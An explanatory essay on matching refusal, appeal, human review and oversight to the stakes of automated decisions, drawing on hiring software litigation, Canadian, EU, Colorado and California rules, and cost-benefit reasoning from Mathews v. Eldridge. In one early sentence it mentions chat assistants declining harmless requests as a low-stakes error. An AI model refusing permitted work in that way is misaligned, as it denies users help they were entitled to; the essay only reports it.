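# How the stakes should shape refusal, appeal and human review in automated decisions

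## What refusal, appeal, human review and stakes mean

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or on their behalf, with little or no human involvement in the individual case. Some of this software learns from data, and some follows fixed rules written by a programmer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, covers both. Such systems sort email, screen job applications and help to rank patients by urgency. The people who design, regulate and study them disagree about whether one set of design principles should govern them all. They also disagree about how the rules should change as mistakes become more serious, including when a system should decline to decide, who may challenge the result, and where a person has to examine the case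 or watch over the system.

Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. The two have very different power over what happens to an applicant.

### Three running cases

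Consumer apps, such as spam filters and chat assistants, are at the low-stakes end of the range. A spam filter might put a genuine message in the junk folder or leave an advertisement for the user to delete. A chat assistant might give a wrong answer or decline a harmless request. The person harmed is usually the user, who can often notice the mistake. Providers rely on this, which makes the user a kind of supervisor. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), commercial chat services warn that they can make mistakes and recommend checking important information, while AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) stop to ask the user for approval.

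A CV screener scores, ranks or filters job applications before a recruiter reads them. A wrong result can deny a suitable applicant an interview, and the applicant may never learn why. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a maker of hiring software, concerns this kind of harm. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) describes the claims of Derek Mobley and four other applicants over forty. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, and they attribute the rejections to age discrimination in its recommendation system. The allegations remain unproven. By November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim and Workday was asking the court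 to break up the group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

Emergency triage sorts patients by urgency so that staff treat the sickest first. Software can suggest the rating. If it rates a patient too low, treatment comes late and the patient may die, and if it rates a patient too high, someone else waits longer. Similar errors can happen before anyone reaches a hospital. The EDPS recounts a 2018 report in which Britain's Care Quality Commission raised concerns about Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot that gave patients health advice. The chatbot had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

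### Refusal, opt-out and override

In a refusal, the system declines to decide or to help. In an opt-out, the person concerned chooses not to have an automated system decide. In an override, a reviewer replaces the system's output. People confuse the three, probably because each interrupts the automation.

Doubt about a case is a common reason for refusal, but software may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers built in a way to stop. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that systems hand unusual cases to people. It gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between a claimant's income records and declared income, alerts an official and hands over the case. A refusal that passes the case to a person is a referral. Chat assistants often refuse without a referral, and the user has to look elsewhere. In triage, a refusal without a referral could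 leave a patient with no rating and nobody aware of it.

A person can opt out even if nobody doubts the system. An applicant may ask for a human reader even though the software would have ranked them first. An override happens only after the system has produced an output and a person with authority thinks it is wrong.

An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or worsens someone's access to something. For example, screening software that rejects an applicant has decided to deny them an interview. Everyday speech calls this a refusal too, so it is easily confused with a system declining to decide. The difference matters because a system that never declines to decide may still turn down many people.

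### When each safeguard acts

When an automated screener handles a job application, refusal comes first, before any decision. The screener might decline to score an applicant with an unusual career history, and a recruiter can then take over the application. The recruitment software company X0PA teaches its customers that its tools may misinterpret such histories and may be less confident about candidates with little recorded data, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

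Human review means that a person examines an individual case, either before or after the decision. A recruiter, for example, can read an application before a rejection goes out or check rejections afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes similar options for AI agents. A person can approve each consequential action in advance or inspect the results after the agent has acted. Under a third option, escalation, the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, halts it.

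Baum and Laux give more weight to whether a decision has taken effect than to how much time has passed. If an employer holds a week's rejections until a recruiter has reviewed them, the recruiter can still change any of them. If the letters went out on Monday, a review on Friday can improve next week's decisions, but somebody has to reopen the old ones to change them.

An appeal is one way to reopen a decision. The affected person starts it after the decision, so they need to know that a decision was made and where to object. Someone using an assistant can often just try again, but a job applicant did not choose the screener. For people in the applicant's position, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for notice, a way to contest the result and an institution that answers for it. An appeal need not lead to human review, because an organisation could respond by running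 the same software again.

Human oversight operates alongside refusal, appeal and review, and concerns many decisions at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate activity by people who monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they divide it into layers. Real-time overseers halt or change outputs before harm occurs. Systemic overseers examine results in bulk and may, for example, have a model retrained after finding that its performance has drifted. Compliance overseers enforce law and contracts. The real-time layer includes a radiologist who corrects the report on a single patient, so oversight and review can overlap there. They differ more when oversight is further from individual cases. An overseer could discover, without reading any applications, that a screening system passes over older applicants at an unusual rate, which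 a reviewer could miss even after reading a hundred applications.

### In, on and over the loop

Baum and Laux distinguish the roles a person can have in an automated decision by what happens without them. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and *on the loop* if the process reaches a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. In an emergency department, a nurse too busy to review any ratings would hold up all of them, right or wrong, if in the loop, but would let them all through if on the loop.

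People use *over the loop* in different ways. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, a supervisor who can take control. It also uses *out of the loop* for systems that no human can override. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reserve "over the loop" for someone who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Their convention is more useful because it separates a manager who reads a monthly summary, and so cannot stop today's decision, from an operator at a live dashboard who can.

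The label also depends on which decision is meant. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2025) summary of the case, Workday argued that its recommendation system cannot reject candidates automatically without the employer's participation, which would make the employer a gate. But a recruiter who works down a ranked list may have had no part in the ranking, and may fill the interview slots before reaching the bottom. The judge found that the allegation that Workday took part in a practice with discriminatory effects was enough for preliminary certification, which let other applicants receive notice and join the case.

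An approval gate can exist without anyone checking the cases. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without examining it is in the loop, because nothing happens without the click, but is not reviewing anything. Nor is this oversight by Baum and Laux's standard, which requires a person who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. The EDPS, drawing on earlier research, gives four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer may have the first two but lack the permission, or the wish, to use them.

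Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong, and overreliance is acting on that tendency. Reviewers often fail in this way. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This is hard to distinguish from honest agreement. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an output and how long they take, since few changes and quick approvals may signal rubber-stamping, though they may also mean the system is accurate. What reviewers see also affects whether they catch errors. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a faulty detail, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

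### What makes up the stakes

Stakes are the harm an error would do to the people affected, regardless of how probable the error is. The PDPC's framework separates the two by plotting the severity of harm against its probability. It also lists other considerations, including whether the harm is reversible, whether the person can obtain recourse, and whether a human could feasibly take part. Four components are enough to describe the running cases.

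| | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Usually a nuisance | Usually easy, if the user looks in the junk folder | Immediate, though delay often does no harm | Very many users |
| CV screener | A lost chance of work and income | Hard once the employer fills the post | Days or weeks | One employer's applicants, or those of many employers |
| Emergency triage | Pain, injury or death | Often impossible | Minutes or hours | One patient per rating, plus others in the queue |

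Which safeguards can still help depends on how quickly harm occurs and whether it can be reversed. An appeal may rescue a job application while the post is open, but it comes too late for a patient who has already deteriorated. Even a prompt correction may not undo all the harm. The EDPS mentions suspects whom officers arrest because a system picked them out, then release after a human assessment. In the fastest cases, no one can intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, where people can only adjust the trigger distance or sensitivity beforehand.

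Even a modest error rate can be serious when a system makes many decisions. Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure includes sound rejections, but if even one in a thousand were wrong, that would be 1.1 million applications. Shared software could also repeat the same mistake when an applicant applies to other employers. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday responds that two different companies built the disputed features, on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

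The components of stakes need not rise together. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company described in the PDPC's framework, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life and that people could not keep up with the volume, so it lets the model allocate trips without human involvement and monitors the model's performance. Emergency triage involves similar time pressure, but errors can cause far more severe harm.

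### Two kinds of error

Triage software can miss a real emergency, a false negative known in this setting as under-triage, or it can rate a stable patient as urgent, a false positive. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, where the risks of a false negative include missed findings and delayed diagnosis, and the risks of a false positive include unnecessary medical interventions.

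With a given tool, reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a patient is an emergency, a miss does harm *M*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. Flagging the patient does less expected harm than not flagging when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the software should flag anyone with more than a 1% chance of being an emergency, and most of the patients it flagged might turn out to be stable. Those stable patients would still take up beds and staff time, so *F* grows as the department fills.

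People can reasonably disagree about the balance between false positives and false negatives. Suade, a company in the PDPC's framework that helps banks produce regulatory data, tunes its model to favour false positives. It found that some customers preferred false negatives, so it lets people adjust the setting. In spam filtering, unlike triage, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative, because it may hide a message the user needed, while junk that gets through is a small annoyance.

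In CV screening, the two kinds of error affect different people. If the software is looking for suitable candidates, a false alarm makes the employer spend an hour with someone unsuitable, which the employer discovers at the interview. When the software misses a suitable applicant, that person loses the chance of an interview. The employer never meets them, and its records won't show the mistake unless the applicant objects or somebody rereads a sample of the rejections.

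## The case for one set of principles, scaled to the cost of error

Spam filters, CV screeners and triage software all make mistakes, and similar measures can limit the damage. People who favour a single set of principles for automated decisions argue from this similarity. They say that software should always signal when it is unsure, that people should be able to correct its errors and dismiss or undo what it has done, and that somebody should be answerable for the results. Applications then differ only in how much of each protection they need. The EDPS (2026) takes roughly this position in a checklist on human intervention. It expects "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter ones where it is low, but it expects organisations to define and document their oversight in every case.

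One reason to scale a single set of principles is that the same system can be used for both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. Someone might ask a chat assistant for a recipe and, two messages later, about a pain in their chest. A recruiter might paste fifty CVs into the same assistant and ask for the best five. Rules based on product type could treat all of this as consumer use, whereas principles that scale with the harm an error could do would require more caution about the chest pain and the CVs. Scaling also gives nearly the same protection to decisions that could do nearly the same harm, so developers gain little by describing a product in a way that puts it just below a threshold.

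The principles may be too vague, since almost any vendor could claim to allow correction and to keep someone answerable. Supporters need a way to work out how much protection a particular decision deserves, and the best-known candidate comes from American constitutional law.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968. In 1972 he told the state agency monitoring his condition, in reply to a questionnaire, that his health had not improved. The government stopped his benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. Powell (1976) set out the majority's test for weighing three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. LexPlug's case summary, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, lists them as the private interest affected; the risk of a wrongful loss under existing procedures, together with the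 probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the money and administrative work involved.

The opinion contains no formula, but the test translates into one without much strain. Suppose a safeguard lowers the error rate from *e*₁ to *e*₂, an error costs the affected person *L*, and the safeguard costs *C* per case. The rule is to add the safeguard when

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *L* > *C*

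If a second look at each case costs $2 and cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, it prevents one error per hundred cases, at a cost of $200. The second look is therefore worthwhile when an error costs more than $200. A newsletter sent to the junk folder costs far less than that, a lost interview may well cost more, and a missed heart attack costs many times more.

The result depends as much on how well the safeguard works as on the stakes. If tired reviewers catch only one error in twenty, the error rate falls from 2% to 1.9%, and the same $2 review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $2,000. If they catch none, the review is never worthwhile. Each added review also has fewer errors left to catch. After the first review has cut the error rate to 1%, another $2 review that halves it again breaks even when an error costs $400.

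Human review is more worthwhile where errors are concentrated. Suppose the software can identify the tenth of cases in which its confidence is lowest, and that 12% of those are wrong, against about 0.9% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. A $2 review that halves the errors now breaks even when an error costs about $33 among the doubtful cases and $450 among the others. This is the economic argument for referral, although it assumes that the software can identify its doubtful cases and that someone has chosen a sensible threshold for refusing.

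Appeals need one more term, because they come after the harm has begun and can restore only the part of the loss that is still recoverable when the decision changes. Powell thought that part was large in Eldridge's case, because Eldridge could still have a full hearing after the payments stopped and would receive back pay if he won. Six years earlier the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, but Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay could not undo all of that harm. The two justices might have accepted the same rule and still disagreed about how much a late correction was worth.

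The parties also disputed the error rate. The share of decisions reversed ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed, depending on which decisions were counted. Anyone who uses the rule has to choose between such figures, and the cost of an error may be no easier to estimate.

The Court's test binds government but not private employers or the makers of chat assistants. They can use the same arithmetic, provided that *L* is the loss to the person affected. An employer that bears none of a rejected applicant's loss has little reason to pay $2 for a review, however high the stakes. A regulator or a conscientious designer can use the rule to decide how much protection to require, but the rule does not ensure that companies will provide it voluntarily.

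### The same principles in consumer software

Designers of everyday products have arrived at similar principles independently of the Supreme Court. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for products that use AI. Forty-nine design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 products, including email, navigation and music recommendation services. Under the guidelines, designers should make clear how well a system performs and have it ask or do less when it is unclear what the user wants. They should also make it easy to dismiss the system's help, correct its mistakes and find out why it acted as it did.

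These have counterparts in higher-stakes settings. Doing less when in doubt is a mild form of refusal. Dismissing an unwanted suggestion is somewhat like opting out, and correcting a mistake serves the same purpose as an appeal, except that the user both raises the objection and decides it, in a few seconds.

Accountability fits less well. Amershi and colleagues focused on what an evaluator can check by inspecting an interface, and none of their 18 guidelines requires a named person to answer for a mistake. This may not matter much for a spam filter, whose user can see the result and correct it. But the user of a CV screener is the recruiter. The screener could follow the guidelines by showing its confidence, explaining its scores and letting the recruiter override them, while the rejected applicant could do nothing. If the principles are to carry over to hiring, the people the system judges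 need some of the powers that consumer guidelines give to users, and someone has to be answerable to them. The Government of Canada's guidance for federal hiring, *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, makes whoever uses an AI tool accountable for the decisions about candidates, regardless of the tool.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has made scaled protection a compulsory procedure. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

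The department first assesses how much impact the system could have. Under the Government of Canada's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), it answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the 169 points puts the system in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II (moderate), up to 75% in Level III (high), and anything higher in Level IV (very high).

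The department completes the questionnaire when design begins, repeats it before the system goes into use, and publishes the final result.

The level then determines some of the department's duties. Other duties, including legal consultation, monitoring outcomes and providing any applicable recourse, apply at every level. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed software to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It did not require outside expert review at Level I, but required review by at least one outside expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV.

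The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human to make the final decision at the top two impact levels. It also proposed that departments tell people about the automation even at Level I, where the 2023 text required no notice, and that staff be able to override decisions at every level. The draft fits the shared-principles view well, since it gives everybody some notice, correction and oversight and adds more as the impact rises.

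The scoring fits this principle less well. Questions about impact, which cover health, rights, economic interests, reversibility and duration, carry only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would score 31% and land in Level II, where both the 2023 text and the draft let software decide alone. That example is extreme, since real systems would pick up points elsewhere, but the deduction for mitigation creates a more likely one. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and belongs in Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, a 15% deduction lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. The department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would hurt the client just as much. Strong mitigation might make errors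 rarer, which is a good reason to relax other safeguards, but the deduction stays at 15% however many errors the measures prevent.

A hiring pilot shows that a cautious department may plan more safeguards than its assigned level requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concern software that interviews job candidates and scores their answers. Under an older version of the assessment tool, the software received 33 points, reduced to 28, which put it in Level I. The Secretariat therefore had no duty to give notice, obtain peer review or have a person decide. It still planned to let candidates choose an in-person assessment instead, to let them appeal, and to review every candidate whatever their score. The score was only one of several inputs to the hiring decision, which lowers the stakes of a single error.

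Those extra protections cost time and money. The Secretariat estimated that in-person assessments would take more than an hour for each of 400 candidates. At an illustrative $50 an hour, an in-person assessment that cut wrong results from 2% to 1% would be worth the expense only if a wrong result cost a candidate more than $5,000. Losing the chance of a permanent job could cost a strong candidate that much, but probably not someone who was unlikely to get the job.

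Comparing systems is awkward as well. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* by Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) gives 46 points after the deduction to an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. That is enough for Level II and well above the interview software's score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* puts another tool, which moves active benefit claims up the queue, at Level I with 30 points. In an emergency department, a patient's place in the queue can decide whether they live, though queueing may be a minor matter in an office.

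Even with the right level, a department may not know what counts as doing enough. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people trying to implement it had looked for an acceptable standard and that nobody had developed one. A rule that a human must decide doesn't specify how long that person should spend on a case or how many errors they should catch.

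### A matrix of influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a quicker method for organisations in any sector. An assessor rates the system's influence on the decision as low, medium or high, then rates the consequence of a wrong decision on the same scale. The second rating considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether someone could detect the error before it did harm. A grid combines the two ratings into an overall risk, which determines the kind of oversight.

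At the highest risk, a human holds the authority to decide and the software only advises, which Kandikatla and Radeljić call "human in command". They put bank loan approval here because the software's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. Their example is software that predicts which students will struggle, which they rate as high in influence but medium in consequence. At low to medium risk, the system runs by itself under supervision. They put appointment scheduling at a clinic here because they rate its influence as medium and the consequence of a mistake as low.

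The running cases show some problems with the grid. A spam filter acts alone, so its influence is high, but the consequence of an error is usually low. That combination gives medium risk, where the range for approving each output overlaps with the range for supervision. On one reading, the grid would require a person to approve every message before it went to the junk folder, which nobody would want. A CV screener that decides who gets an interview and triage software that sets the order of treatment both have high influence and high consequence, so they fall in the same square and get the same prescription.

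The grid does not include speed. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review causes delay and may get in the way during a medical emergency. Yet they also call for humans to confirm or strictly command collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles. There may be no time for either, as Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking showed.

### Why hiring and triage need different safeguards

Hiring usually leaves time for both review and appeal, but a wrong rejection is easy to miss, especially if nobody reads the rejected applications. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in which 37% said they fully automated rejections.

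This affects which cases a reviewer should read. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist may find unsuitable people the software selected, but will not find suitable people it rejected. In the ICO's example of meaningful human involvement, the recruiter goes through every candidate's score and interview responses before deciding whom to reject. Where that costs too much, reviewing a random sample of rejections would at least let the employer estimate how often the software wrongly rejects people. An appeal can also help if applicants have some idea why the software marked them down.

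In triage, the harm from an error may be mostly irreversible after a few minutes, so review has to happen before the patient goes back to the waiting room. Besides the expense of the nurse's wages, spending two minutes checking one rating can add two minutes to everyone else's wait. In a crowded department, a second look at every patient could do more harm than it prevents.

Triage errors can be easier to catch than hiring errors because the patient is still in the building, and staff who keep checking may see them getting worse and so catch a mistake that a single review missed. Refusal also has to work differently in triage. Screening software that declines to score an unusual CV can leave it for a recruiter until Monday, but triage software that declines to rate a patient should alert a nurse at once and treat the patient as urgent until the nurse arrives.

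Severity alone, then, does not pick the safeguard. A defender of shared principles can accept this without giving up much. The cost rule still works if a designer applies it to each safeguard separately, because an appeal that recovers most of the loss in one setting may recover almost none in another. The casualty is the single score. Canada's questionnaire includes reversibility and duration, and the matrix includes detectability, but both methods add these to other considerations and then read the safeguard off the total. Someone told only that a system is "Level III" or "high risk" cannot tell whether its errors are fast or slow, hidden or obvious. Keeping those properties apart gives a more useful guide:

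| | How errors behave | Refusal | Human review | Appeal | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Easy to reverse; immediate; visible if the user looks | Leave doubtful messages in the inbox | The user checks the junk folder | The user moves the message back | The provider tracks how often users rescue messages |
| CV screener | Reversible until the employer fills the post; slow; hidden | Refer unusual CVs to a recruiter | A recruiter checks rejections before they go out | Useful if applicants get notice and reasons in time | The employer samples rejections and compares groups |
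| Emergency triage | Often irreversible; harm within minutes; visible if staff keep checking | Alert a nurse and treat the patient as urgent meanwhile | A nurse checks doubtful ratings immediately | Too late for the patient, though it may help later ones | Staff recheck waiting patients and can override ratings |

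## The case for separate rules above a legal threshold

Choosing safeguards to suit the kinds of errors a system makes takes information and good faith, and the organisation that chooses them is often the one that would pay for them. People who favour a legal threshold would rather have legislators choose once, so that decisions on a published list carry fixed duties and other automated decisions carry few or none.

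A list of covered uses makes the rules predictable. A company planning a CV screener can see that hiring is on the list before anyone writes code, whereas a Canadian department has to complete the impact questionnaire before it learns its system's level. A list also helps the people affected, since an applicant can easily tell whether a right given to "anyone rejected for a job with the help of software" covers them.

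A threshold also exempts low-stakes software from procedure. Even documenting that a system needs no safeguards takes time. Suppose a company runs fifty small automations for tasks such as sorting email and booking rooms, and each assessment takes two days. It would spend a hundred working days establishing that almost none of them need safeguards. With a list, it could rule out most of them in an afternoon.

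The third argument is that a legal threshold can direct scarce reviewers to high-stakes decisions. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 automated decisions a week, 500 of them job rejections, and its reviewers can examine 500 cases. If they sample evenly, they will read about 25 of the rejections. If the law requires review only for rejections, they can read them all. As defenders of scaled principles would point out, an employer that weighed the stakes honestly would also assign its reviewers to the rejections, but a statutory list does not leave that judgement to the employer.

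The drawback of a threshold is that companies gain by keeping their software just below it, an incentive that scaling the rules with the stakes largely avoids. How easily they can do so depends on what the threshold measures. In the EU's AI Act, it is mainly the system's purpose. In California's privacy rules, as in an older provision of EU data protection law, it is how little a human contributes. In Colorado, it is whether the software's output influenced a serious decision.

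### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The list includes software for filtering job applications, evaluating job candidates and triaging emergency patients, but not spam filtering.

Article 6(3) still exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a screener that scores applicants almost certainly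 would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work.

The provider (the company that develops the system) makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Under Article 80, those authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

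Article 14 requires systems that stay on the list to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so they still vary somewhat among systems above the threshold. Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

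Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person whom the decision significantly harms a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not entitle them to a new decision, so a rejected applicant could learn that a low score for experience counted against them and still have no right under the Act to make a recruiter reconsider.

These duties do not yet apply to the listed uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an employer could keep using an older screening tool for some time without the duties applying.

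### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives some applicants a right to human intervention. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

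The word "solely" leaves a gap. If a bank clerk formally refuses a loan because a credit agency's software produced a low score, the bank can point to the clerk and the agency can say that it only supplied a number. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

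The ruling may apply to hiring, since a recruiter who never opens a low-scoring application draws strongly on the score. But SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own account, whereas a hiring-software vendor may process applications on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer is more likely than the vendor to be responsible under Article 22.

The article does not forbid all automated shortlisting. Europe's data protection authorities accepted, in guidelines that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later endorsed, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. The EDPB brings together the national authorities and is separate from the EDPS. It has chosen recruitment as the subject those authorities will investigate in parallel for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Recruiters may therefore face questions under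 the GDPR before their AI Act duties begin.

### Colorado's seven domains

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the old one's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, by the law firm Davis Polk. It leaves mostly notice, correction and review after an adverse outcome.

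The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage. It also specifically excludes spam filters and any chat assistant that is not marketed for consequential decisions and whose terms forbid that use.

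The low-stakes exclusion applies only where the routine process does not materially influence someone's access to a covered opportunity. A program that books interview slots is probably exempt, but it might not be if it dropped every applicant who was unavailable on Tuesday. The act therefore lists the serious domains, but coverage within them still depends on the software's effect.

The act largely excludes emergency triage, the gravest of the running cases. It exempts health-care providers that are covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA and operate from within Colorado, except in their employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. A Denver hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but a patient whose urgency is underrated by software has no right to review under this act. In an emergency,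 review would come too late anyway. Still, a law that sets its scope by sector and existing regulator does not always require review of the decisions with the highest stakes.

Above the legal threshold, a person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and have enough information to understand the system's output, including its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output".

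The right extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The employment law firm Littler noted in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that employers may sometimes have a reasonable argument that the right does not cover them. The Colorado Department of Law tried to limit that argument in an August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which it has since revised. The draft put the burden of proof on the deployer. It called for weighing the harm, its reversibility and the value of looking at the evidence against the cost of review, the deployer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. It presumed that review was reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

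Those factors are close to the ones Powell weighed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Colorado's legislators set a legal threshold, and the officials implementing it soon had to scale the duties above it. The draft presumed that a basic need, such as housing, qualified, but a lost job interview might or might not have.

### When a score counts as an influence

Colorado's act covers software only if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Employers could dispute whether the software meets this test in almost every case, because only the recruiter knows how much the score mattered.

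Under the attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, an output such as a score or ranking is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Matt Staney, who writes about recruiting, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026).

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. It also helps if the decision departed from the software's output. In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything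 else cannot rebut the presumption.

The presumption settles only whether the software is covered, not whether the employer discriminated or the rejection was wrong. It also makes coverage harder to predict than a list of uses would, since an employer might not know whether a screening tool is covered until it has seen what each recruiter did. A cautious employer would assume that any tool that shows scores to recruiters is covered, and would send the notices.

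### California's two ways out

California's automated-decision rules, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement.

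Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets these conditions, the rules treat the decision as a human one and the automated-decision duties do not apply. Small employers may be outside the rules, because the privacy law applies only to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, or with large holdings of personal data or substantial income from selling it. Colorado has no such size threshold.

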